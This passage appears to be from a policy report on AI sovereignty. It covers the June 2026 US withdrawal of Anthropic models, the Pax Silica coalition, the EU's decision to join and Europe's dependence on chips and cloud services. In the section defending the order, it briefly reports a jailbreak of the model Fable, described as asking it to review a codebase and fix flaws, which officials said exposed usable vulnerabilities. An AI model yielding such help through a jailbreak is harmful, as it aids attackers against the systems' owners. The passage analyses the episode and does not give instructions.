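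The June order is the evidence for the second premise, that the producing state can revoke access. The United States did so in days, at first without exempting allies, and customers usually had no contractual remedy. Attackers may keep much of their capability, because they can use open-weight models or get into closed ones through ordinary accounts. A country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while its attackers still have nearly equivalent ones.

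The third premise is that most states cannot build their own frontier models. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost over $1 billion each by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. National programmes also tend to rely on the country they are meant to reduce dependence on. About 70% of the projects in one index of sovereign AI involve a foreign partner, usually American.

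A state could instead build a model as capable as last year's best, since algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski regard such a model as a useful minimum, enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code. It would not match an attacker who has the newest systems.

They answer three objections:

- **Controls on models will fail anyway.** American limits on exporting encryption collapsed by 2000 because people could copy software freely. The paper replies that controls can fail slowly, and that a state shut out for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime.
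- **AI hacking ability may level off.** This would make an older model good enough for longer. But the British tests recorded a nearly sixfold improvement in 18 months, so the paper considers it imprudent to plan on a plateau.
- **June 2026 may have been an aberration.** Access did return within weeks. But governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked, and the review of models before release points to a lasting change.

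The answer to the third objection depends most on future events. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 supports the objection, because the government influenced a second company's release within two weeks of the first letter. But that restriction also ended quickly, and a few weeks in summer 2026 are a small sample.

### A remedy in layers

Since no single measure restores what a dependent state could lose, Woodward and Rogoyski propose several at once.

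Governments would first negotiate guarantees of access, alone or in coalitions, as they already do for energy and defence supplies. A guarantee would specify when the producing state may restrict a model, require that state to consult in advance, exempt allies, and provide remedies if that state breaks the terms. The paper suggests using strengths elsewhere in the supply chain, such as ASML's lithography machines, as bargaining power.

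The next layer is domestic *inference*, which means running models someone else has trained in data centres at home. This costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They would store its weights locally and regularly practise switching over.

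Open-weight models have limits as a fallback. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is so large that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. In a joint British and American test on 41 recent browser-engine vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on about half. Access is also politically uncertain. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could also stop its companies from releasing new ones. The paper therefore recommends storing the weights domestically, so that a later ban on a download site would not remove them.

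Smaller states could pool money for shared data centres. All would need people who can test and adapt models. A poor country should fund ordinary security, such as installing software patches promptly, before any of this. Fine-tuning a model for a national language costs only single-digit millions.

The layers protect against different losses. A local fallback keeps a hospital's systems working after a withdrawal, but only a guarantee could preserve access to frontier models. A dependent state has less control over a guarantee than over the other layers.

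### The comparison with GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation to show why allies may not trust such a promise. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS). It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In response, other powers together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems: Galileo in Europe, a restored GLONASS in Russia and BeiDou in China. European governments paid for Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States because they could not be sure it would never withhold the GPS signal.

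According to the paper, assurances on AI are likely to be even less credible, because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

The comparison with Galileo predicts what allies will want better than what they can achieve. A navigation system does a fixed job, so Europe could catch up by building one that did the same. An AI model that matches today's frontier falls behind within a year or so, and keeping up requires a more expensive training run each time. Galileo is a good reason to expect Europe to spend on AI, but the paper's own third premise implies that this spending is unlikely to produce an equivalent of Galileo.

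### The case for acting alone

The administration defended the order by citing a security risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and described the order as a reluctant last resort. If this is right, delaying the order would have given attackers more time to use the jailbreak.

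Consultation would have taken much longer than that. The Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, came eight months after the American ones. Even a few days of talks with allies would have left Fable online in the meantime, and might have spread knowledge of the jailbreak. The United States also did not need its allies' help, because it had authority over the only company that supplied the model.

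Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. It says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also says OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, could find them too. If that is right, the order denied attackers very little, since they could get the same help from another American company. Christakis notes a New York Times report that some officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. The full evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the jailbreak was serious.

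Even if speed was necessary, it justifies the first days of the order better than the two weeks that followed. Officials had time before 26 June to ask which allied defenders needed Mythos 5, but the approval Anthropic announced that day covered American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers set up access schemes in advance for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. The government could then order a general withdrawal within hours while these groups kept their access.

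## Pax Silica and the EU's decision to join

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI. The State Department launched it in Washington in December 2025, and the European Commission signed its declaration on behalf of the EU in the last week of June 2026. When the EU joined this partnership on trusted technology, Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline because of the American order of 12 June, which had shown how quickly the US government could withdraw such technology.

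### What the declaration commits signatories to

The declaration consists of about a dozen short paragraphs. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the December 2025 text. The opening paragraphs state shared beliefs, for example that economic security depends on reliable supply chains and that AI is reorganising the world economy. The later paragraphs describe what the signatories will try to do.

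Pax Silica's signatories encourage joint projects at every layer of the AI stack, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, and want private companies to provide much of the capital. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to all these layers. They also aim to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect private investment from dumping and from overcapacity that other states subsidise.

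Some clauses come closer to policy. The signatories recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology, which could include export controls, although the declaration never mentions them. They also plan to cooperate on investment security, which would include screening foreign takeovers, and to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against other countries' non-market practices. The declaration does not name China, but the signatories seek to build only data networks that are free from control by "countries or entities of concern".

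The declaration is not legally binding and has no deadlines, budget, secretariat or penalties. If the United States stopped a Dutch hospital from using an American model, the Dutch government could complain, citing the access clause, but it would have no court to go to and no claim to compensation.

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, gave few details when journalists asked in December 2025 what signatories would have to do. According to Science|Business, he mentioned information sharing but did not directly answer when asked whether members would have to reduce exports to China.

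### Two versions of the text

The Lithuanian government published a version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* in 2026 that mostly matches the December text word for word. A few changes only reorder or reword a phrase, but the ones below make the text milder.

| Subject | December 2025 | Version published by Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership | Recalls President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy | No such paragraph |
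| Dependencies | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Protecting technology | "coordinating the enforcement" of policies against "countries or entities of concern" | "cooperation on the enforcement", with no mention of such countries |
| Non-market practices | Those "of third countries" | No mention of third countries |
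| Data networks | "only trusted information networks", free from control by countries of concern | "trusted information networks" |

The change from "coercive" to "excessive" lets a European government sign the milder text and still try to buy less from the United States. A coercive dependency implies a hostile supplier, which in this setting means China, whereas an excessive one could be on any supplier, including an American cloud company. Dropping "only" from the clause on networks also makes things easier for countries whose networks still contain Chinese equipment.

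It is not publicly known which version the EU signed. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces the signature without reproducing the text. The milder version is more likely, because it fits the assurances the Commission gave member states before signing and because an EU country preparing to join published it. But this is an inference. The United States may have revised the text for everyone, or different members may have signed different versions.

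### Who belongs

Accounts of the launch disagree about who signed. Real Instituto Elcano counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founding members, and NE Global lists both among the countries that inaugurated the coalition. But Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* names seven signatories and describes the Netherlands and the Emirates as attending without signing. Particle.news is an aggregator, but later events support its account. Science|Business reported in January that the Netherlands had not signed, and the Dutch trade minister signed only in June. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests.

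| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, United Kingdom, Israel, Singapore |
| By January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| By 1 June 2026 | Greece, Finland, Sweden |
| By 25 June 2026 | EU, Netherlands, Germany, Norway, Philippines, Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan |

The last row relies mainly on the member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) reports that Helberg also expected Chile and Panama to join that week, for a total of 24 countries. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* says Italy has confirmed its participation too. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives the same total of 24 countries and adds the EU and Taiwan, although The National's list omits Taiwan. Some reports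 confuse the coalition's members with the 35 signatories of a separate statement on AI opportunity, signed at the June summit.

Membership has kept growing in Europe. An August 2026 Lithuanian government note, *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybės kanceliarija, 2026), sets out a foreign ministry proposal that Lithuania join. Canada and Mexico remain outside, and Bean lists their absence among the main criticisms of the coalition.

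Pax Silica's membership has also become more varied as it has grown. Real Instituto Elcano first described it as a club for countries with frontier capabilities, and said India and several south-east Asian countries were absent because they lacked them. India joined soon afterwards. The members now also include Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, which have minerals rather than advanced chip industries, and Panama, which has a major shipping canal. This breadth makes sense for a coalition that wants to secure whole supply chains, but it will make agreement harder on measures as specific as export controls.

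### From guest to signatory

The EU did not join at first, partly for political reasons. In January 2026 Helberg spoke of "some real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU over software and AI, and said members had to be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". President Trump was threatening to take over Greenland at the time. Julia Hess of the Berlin think tank Interface told Science|Business that the United States was pressing the EU to relax its regulation in return for admission. But Helberg also said Europe should have a seat at the table, and the United States had an obvious reason to want one European company's home country to join.

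A working party of national officials had Pax Silica on its agenda for 19 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). The Commission then sought a mandate to negotiate. Member states' ambassadors in Brussels were due to grant it on 27 March, but France would have voted against, according to Paulic's *Semiconductors*. French officials feared that the coalition would mainly serve American economic interests and that the United States would dominate its governance and technology. France has disputed reports that it alone held up the mandate. Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’—no new date for green light from EU27* reported that another meeting on 16 April set no new date for approval, although the Commission and the American government wanted to finish by mid-May.

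The EU then came under pressure from both the United States and its own members. Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica* describes months of American lobbying in Brussels. Greece, Finland and Sweden had also joined on their own, which weakened the case for waiting. *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining so that the EU could present a united front. Real Instituto Elcano had argued that the United States preferred to deal with European countries one by one, so joining as a bloc was partly defensive. This strategy only partly worked, because the Netherlands and Germany also signed separately.

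France and several other governments asked for assurances before they agreed. The Commission gave them in a statement to the Council, described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. According to the statement, the declaration is not legally binding and does not limit the EU's freedom to regulate or change the division of powers between the Union and its members. Export controls and investment screening remain under existing EU law. The Commission also promised to consult the Council before meetings and about any change to the initiative. The United States told the Commission that Pax Silica would not replace the G7's work on minerals and economic security.

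The Commission's statement also said that it was joining on the understanding that a joint statement with the United States in August 2025 guaranteed the EU access to advanced semiconductors. It said it would ask the United States to confirm this "without any export restrictions". European governments had good reason to want written confirmation, because the American framework of January 2025 would have capped chip imports in 17 EU countries, and the August 2025 deal envisaged that the EU would buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The Commission's June announcement does not mention any such confirmation. Since November, the American rule on rented computing power has also applied to some chip deliveries to Europe.

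EU ambassadors approved signing Pax Silica on 3 June without discussion. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) lists the decision as item 48, "Authorisation to sign a non-binding instrument". Ministers were due to adopt the authorisation on 8 June, also without debate, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign, a spokesperson said in Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026).

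The ambassadors had therefore decided nine days before the American order against Anthropic. Before signing, the Commission publicly cited the episode as a reason for technological sovereignty, but it still signed on schedule. In its announcement, the Commission argued that Pax Silica will strengthen supply chains, improve coordination among trusted partners and create openings for European companies. It also argued that international cooperation contributes to sovereignty, and mentioned the Technological Sovereignty Package it had adopted shortly before to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

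The Dutch government gave similar reasons for joining. Government.nl's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) states that membership will help the country strengthen its economic security and keep its leading role in the chip industry. Trade minister Sjoerdsma signed during the June visit to Washington that included the angry talks about the MATCH Act. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* notes that the two governments still disagreed about restrictions on sales to China. After the Netherlands joined, Congress continued with the bill and the Dutch government continued to oppose it.

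Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU's decision process as orderly but invisible, because the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and the Commission published no impact assessment. It adds that nobody considered the decision together with America's new law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar), which it sees as a second form of dependence.

The procedure was normal for a non-binding text. Parliament must consent to many treaties, and at the same series of meetings the ambassadors were preparing a request for its consent to an agreement with Andorra and San Marino. A political declaration doesn't require that consent, so the word "binding" in the article's title is legally wrong. But governments can use non-binding declarations to guide later laws and budgets, and Parliament would be asked to approve those only after the EU had committed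 itself politically. A debate in May would have caused the Commission little difficulty.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Helberg convened members in San Francisco to sign a second, broader text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Ten countries signed, none of them EU members: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten had joined Pax Silica by February.

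The new declaration links economic security directly to national security. Signatories agree to treat protecting AI supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) emphasises the aim of preventing unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Helberg argues for sharing the task because a chip may be designed in one country, made with a machine from another and shipped through a port in a third, so a gap in one country can undo the efforts of the others.

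*US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that signatories intend to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include software, materials, components and the knowledge needed to make them, especially where they could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, transport and logistics, communications, energy and the digital platforms that connect them.

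The signatories also plan five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of technology

Working groups would give the coalition some of the permanent structure that the first declaration lacks. But the new text contains no common list of controlled technology and no binding restrictions on exports to China, as noted in 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. The results will depend on what each government does.

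According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), European governments were concerned in the days before the signing that the pact's definitions were vague, that its text used the word "superintelligence", and that it might limit the EU's freedom to regulate.

The first and third concerns are connected. A definition of critical infrastructure that includes ports and digital platforms covers much of what European governments regulate. For example, a Chinese state-owned company controls the Greek port of Piraeus, and the United States could cite the declaration when asking Greece to reduce that company's role. Greece would have no legal duty to agree, but it would be refusing something it had endorsed in principle.

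The argument over "superintelligence" is harder to assess because the governments' detailed objections are not public. The word usually means AI far more capable than humans, but American officials now apply it more loosely. The Commerce Department's November announcement on rented computing power, for example, uses "American Super Intelligence Technology" to mean chips already on the market. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) has "super intelligence supply chains" in its headline. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published five days before the San Francisco signing, refers to "frontier models". European officials may have worried that a loosely defined word would later make it unclear which systems the pact covers.

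The Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were nevertheless expected to sign within days. None of the four appears to have publicly confirmed a signature by early December. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), published on 3 December, still counts ten signatories, but it is datelined 17 November, so it is weak evidence about the following two weeks. One or more of the four may have signed quietly. A delay would not be surprising, since the Commission needed several months of talks with member states before it signed the first, narrower text.

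### Money announced and money spent

It is unclear whether the funding announced for Pax Silica is available. On 26 March 2026, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million of foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more, and said it would work with Congress on the allocation. Congress must appropriate such money before an agency can commit it and pay it out. Bureaucracy Times searched public records and could not establish that any of the $250 million had been appropriated, committed or paid out.

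Even if the United States spent the full amount, it would buy little in an industry where a single cluster of 100,000 AI accelerators costs at least $3 billion. The fund could help finance a mineral refinery or attract private investors to one, but it could not pay for a new supply chain.

The cargo-verification project in Panama, known as the Silicon Highway, has got slightly further. On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build a system that would check shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate which ones are risky, and let approved cargo through customs faster. If a crate of servers were shipped from Taiwan to Brazil, for example, the system might compare its manifest, customs declaration and shipping records at Panama, then send it for inspection if they disagreed. This could help catch smugglers who disguise controlled chips as ordinary electronics.

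Applications closed after only eight days. The department proposed up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and possible expansion to other countries, but the official listing showed estimated total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times writes that this discrepancy needs clarification but does not prove the money was unavailable. By 17 November, it had found no confirmed winner, committed money or sign that the system was operating.

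The project would also let whoever runs it see who is trading what with whom, because it would collect manifests and customs records from many countries. Farrell and Newman described this panopticon effect for financial messages. The published documents do not specify who could use the data, how a company could correct an error, or what would happen to shippers that fail to qualify for faster treatment. National customs officers would keep the legal power to approve or refuse cargo.

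The largest project is an industrial hub for manufacturing and data centres at New Clark City in the Philippines, about two hours from Manila. The planned site is about the size of 3,000 football fields. The government estimates that the hub will use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each. Maxwell, citing The New York Times, reports that more than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. They fear that the hub will strain scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Tens of thousands of people protested against it in November.

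The Philippine government has agreed to develop the hub, but the protests could delay construction or change the plans. They also show that diversifying a supply chain can burden people who had no part in the decision. Refineries, data centres and factories need land, power and water, and they face local opposition in the coalition's rich members too. San Francisco, where the second declaration was signed, had imposed a moratorium on new data centres a month earlier.

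The US Senate's appropriations committee has asked for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. The request appears in explanatory material for the 2027 budget and is not yet known to be a legal requirement. The strategy would not necessarily reveal which projects receive money.

### Whether the coalition pools strengths or locks members in

Supporters note that no country controls every stage of the AI supply chain, so members with different industries can fill one another's gaps. The coalition also includes countries whose main contribution is money. Real Instituto Elcano points to the Emirates' sovereign wealth funds and to Britain, where venture capital investment in 2025 reached $23.6 billion, as much as in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined. An Australian mine, a refinery financed from Abu Dhabi and a Japanese magnet factory could together replace one Chinese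 supplier, but none would be a safe investment without the other two. Coordination could help each investor trust that the other stages will be built.

The main reply is that the declaration itself coordinates nothing. Real Instituto Elcano regards it as a declaration of intent that adds no new semiconductor policy, and Hess called it "a largely symbolic gesture". Hess also expected investments to take five or, more realistically, ten years to produce results, well after the current American administration ends. The working groups and the projects in Panama and the Philippines are attempts to go further, but they are too new to have shown any results. For now, the evidence for pooling is mostly that members have complementary industries, which was true before the coalition existed.

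Critics of membership argue that it ties Europe more closely to American technology and rules. French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe. They can cite Helberg's statement, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, that the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". Real Instituto Elcano makes a more measured version of the argument. It distinguishes allies, which help build the system, from clients, which only buy from it, and concludes that the United States sets the terms for both. It also expects the coalition to discourage any new chokepoint company, such as a second ASML, from emerging without close cooperation with the United States.

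Defenders reply that Europe depends on American chips whether or not it signs. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, they see joining as a choice to shape the rules from inside instead of having others impose them. The declaration also does not require members to buy American products, and the EU can leave or ignore it without legal consequences. Helberg presents the coalition as protection against dependence on hostile suppliers. ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports that he used the phrase "weaponised dependency" when India joined.

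The fear that the declaration alone will create lock-in is therefore overstated. Europe's dependence comes from a lack of domestic alternatives and from the reach of American law, and both existed before June. Membership could still increase that dependence gradually if joint projects adopt American standards and European companies build around them.

The promised benefits of membership are also doubtful. Real Instituto Elcano expects allies to have priority over clients in a crisis, but the United States has not consistently treated members better so far. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later the new American licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Singapore took effect. The Netherlands faces the MATCH Act despite its membership. Influence as a member may still be worth having, but neither case suggests that it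 has changed an American decision yet.

### China's response

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, calling AI the common wealth of humanity and saying that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to 观察者网. The spokesperson announced no measures against the signatories. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week, which gave both governments a reason for restraint.

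Chinese commentators were more specific when the EU joined in June. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University, told the state-owned Global Times that Europe might face American extraterritorial restrictions and pressure to buy American products. Ding also stressed that the declaration is unenforceable. Both points can hold only if the pressure comes from outside the declaration, and most of it does. American export rules already apply to European companies, and the chip purchases are part of a separate trade deal. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, argued in the same article that political exclusion would raise costs and could not create a stable supply chain without the necessary industrial capacity.

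Xiang's argument is correct about the near term, since Pax Silica members cannot yet replace China's rare-earth refineries. But that is also a reason to build their own refining capacity, as the coalition's supporters say they want to do. China could discourage them more directly than through statements by restricting mineral exports to particular members, as it has done in earlier disputes, or by selling refined metals so cheaply that new refineries elsewhere lose money.

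## What the EU supplies, what it lacks, and how it tries to depend less on others

When the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, it brought one product that no other member could make, ASML's EUV machines. It still bought most of its AI chips, cloud services and frontier models from American companies.

### How much leverage ASML gives

An EUV machine contains parts from several countries. A laser from Trumpf, in southern Germany, hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors from Zeiss, another German company, guide the light to the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML makes key parts of the light source in San Diego, at a business it bought in 2013.

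The Netherlands has little left to threaten China with. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there, so the Netherlands could add pressure only by restricting older machines, spare parts and servicing. That would be expensive because ASML has large sales in China. Threats also work best when the target can avoid the penalty by changing course, but China has no reason to think concessions would bring it EUV machines while the United States opposes the sale.

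The EU has more leverage over the United States, at least in theory. Suppose the American government blocked deliveries of AI chips to Europe, and the Dutch government responded by stopping EUV exports to Intel and TSMC. Installed machines would keep running for a while, but ASML's engineers maintain them, and new factories in Arizona could not open on time. The shortage would hurt Europe too, because TSMC makes the accelerators that European data centres buy. The United States could also withhold the parts from San Diego, which would prevent ASML from completing new machines for anyone. Because both sides would suffer so much, the threat to stop EUV exports is better suited to deterring a complete cut-off than to winning a dispute over tariffs or a licensing rule.

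The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, would bear most of the harm from such a threat, while all 27 EU members would share the benefit. Real Instituto Elcano points out that Dutch policy has centred on protecting ASML, even when that meant accepting restrictions aligned with American ones. The Netherlands is unlikely to risk the company's business to secure, say, French access to an American model.

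### Research, car chips and power chips

Europe's leading chip research centre is imec, in Leuven, Belgium. Competing companies, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC, pay to develop manufacturing methods together in its clean rooms years before they use them in production. This gives European researchers early knowledge of where the technology is going, but it gives Europe little power to coerce others, because the partners take the results home and a company shut out today would not be affected for several years. Europe also has few factories that could use imec's most advanced work.

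Infineon in Germany, NXP in the Netherlands and the French-Italian STMicroelectronics are among the world's main suppliers of chips for cars and for converting electric power. AI data centres also need power chips for their servers' power supplies. China is one of the largest markets for all three firms, but American, Japanese and Chinese companies sell competing products, so a European export ban would mostly lead Chinese customers to buy from those competitors.

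These chipmakers also depend on Chinese raw materials. Some of the most efficient power chips use gallium, and China produces about 90% of the world's supply. The *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association, reports that China's total gallium exports fell to 3 kilograms in April 2026. European buyers went two months without meaningful supplies. In May exports recovered to about 6,200 kilograms, of which 6,000 went to Japan. China had not announced a ban, so its licensing officials could favour one country over another without explaining why.

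### What Europe buys from others

The EU is "almost entirely dependent" on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's proposed *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Intel runs EUV machines at its factory in Ireland, but it is an American company and mainly makes its own processors there. No European company sells an AI accelerator that competes with Nvidia's at scale.

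European providers' share of the EU cloud computing market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), another proposed law. Three foreign companies hold more than 70% of the market. According to the proposal, foreign laws could force foreign providers to hand over data, and a foreign decision could interrupt their services.

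The EU is just as short of frontier models. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) counted 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a common threshold for the largest systems. American companies trained 28, Chinese companies six, and France's Mistral two. The count dates from October 2025 and probably understates China's share, since many Chinese developers do not disclose how much computing they use.

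The EU has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has nearly 75%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* puts Europe's share at 4.8%. Both publications draw their figures from Epoch AI.

RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* estimates that Europe had computing capacity equivalent to about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million for the United States. By 2030, it projects the equivalent of 3.2 million for Europe and at least 19.4 million for the United States. Europe's capacity would rise from 9% to about 16% of the American total, but the absolute gap would be more than 12 times as large. Even that relative gain is uncertain, because the European projection includes planned sites that may never open.

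AI infrastructure located in Europe is also not always under European control. Yurieva notes in *Who moves next in the global AI race?* that Microsoft and the British company Nscale are building one of Europe's largest AI sites at Sines, in Portugal. Portuguese courts have authority over the building, but Microsoft still has to obey American law. European investors also put $6.2 billion into American AI companies in 2025, almost as much as the $6.8 billion they invested in local ones.

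### The first Chips Act and its 20% target

The EU's first Chips Act took effect in September 2023, after the pandemic had left carmakers short of chips. It was meant to help raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. The Act paid for research lines and design support, let governments subsidise factories that were the first of their kind in Europe, and set up a system to monitor shortages. The announced total was €43 billion of investment, most of it from national budgets and companies.

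The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the Union was very unlikely to reach the target. It cited the Commission's forecast that the share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. World demand was growing so fast that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to double its share. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the expected funding, so it had little say over whether the factories went ahead. Intel, for example, cancelled an advanced plant in Magdeburg even though Germany had offered it about €10 billion towards the project.

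The Act still attracted a good deal of investment. The Commission's new proposal puts public and private commitments to production facilities at €52 billion. A narrower count, in the Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, gives €33 billion for plants with approved state aid. Most of these plants make older types of chip, which are useful to European industry but cannot replace an Nvidia accelerator.

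The Commission's measure of Europe's share also makes progress hard to see. According to a footnote in the new proposal, the "less than 10%" figure counts the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, including makers of equipment and materials. It therefore includes ASML's sales but not revenue from Intel's Irish factory. Several large foreign-owned plants could open in Europe and hardly raise the figure.

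The market has since grown much faster than the Commission expected. Its proposal cites forecasts that chip sales will pass $1 trillion in 2026 and reach $1.6 trillion in 2030. *Chips act 2.0* (2026), an October briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service, already projects $1.51 trillion for 2026, up from $796 billion in 2025. European chipmakers would have to increase their sales by about 90% in one year to keep their share. They sell few of the AI processors and memory chips behind this growth, so their share will probably fall even if they do well in their own markets.

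### What the June 2026 package would change

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package of two proposed laws and two strategies. One of the laws, Chips Act 2.0, would replace the first Chips Act and try to correct that Act's emphasis on building large factories. Governments could subsidise first-of-a-kind projects along the whole supply chain, including chip design, materials, equipment and packaging. Public bodies buying equipment for essential services could consider security of supply as well as price, which might help European suppliers that charge more.

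The most ambitious part is a plan to build the EU's first factory that combines leading-edge chipmaking with advanced packaging, so that it could produce AI chips. Pilot production might start between 2030 and 2033. No company has committed to running the factory, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have much experience of making such chips in volume, so Europe might invite a foreign company to run it. The factory would still reduce Europe's dependence on factories abroad and offer protection against a war or blockade around Taiwan, but it would protect less well against American export law.

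Funding is also uncertain. Much of it would have to come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, and governments had not agreed on the amounts when they adopted a partial position on the new competitiveness fund in June. Smaller programmes are moving faster, and Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reported one for start-ups in November.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to provide customers for European chips by encouraging new data centres. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by creating special zones and simplifying building procedures. It also wants European providers to double their share of the cloud market to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

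Public purchasing would be the main tool for this. The Act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services, based on how well a service protects data and operations from foreign interference. A government that wants to move its tax records to the cloud would first have to assess the harm that a leak or an interruption could do, then decide which level the service must meet. A museum's website would probably need much less protection. Companies from partner countries could also qualify if they met the required level.

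According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), non-European companies are among those who call the proposal discriminatory. Irion (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, arguing that the Act would probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on a few suppliers as an information-security risk. A government can reduce such a risk by checking its current supplier's safeguards more carefully, without switching to another supplier. The outcome will depend on how many services governments place in the upper levels, which they may hesitate to do if European alternatives are more expensive or less capable.

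| Measure | Legal force | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 | Binding once adopted | Before Parliament and the Council; final adoption planned for the second quarter of 2027 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Binding once adopted | Before Parliament and the Council |
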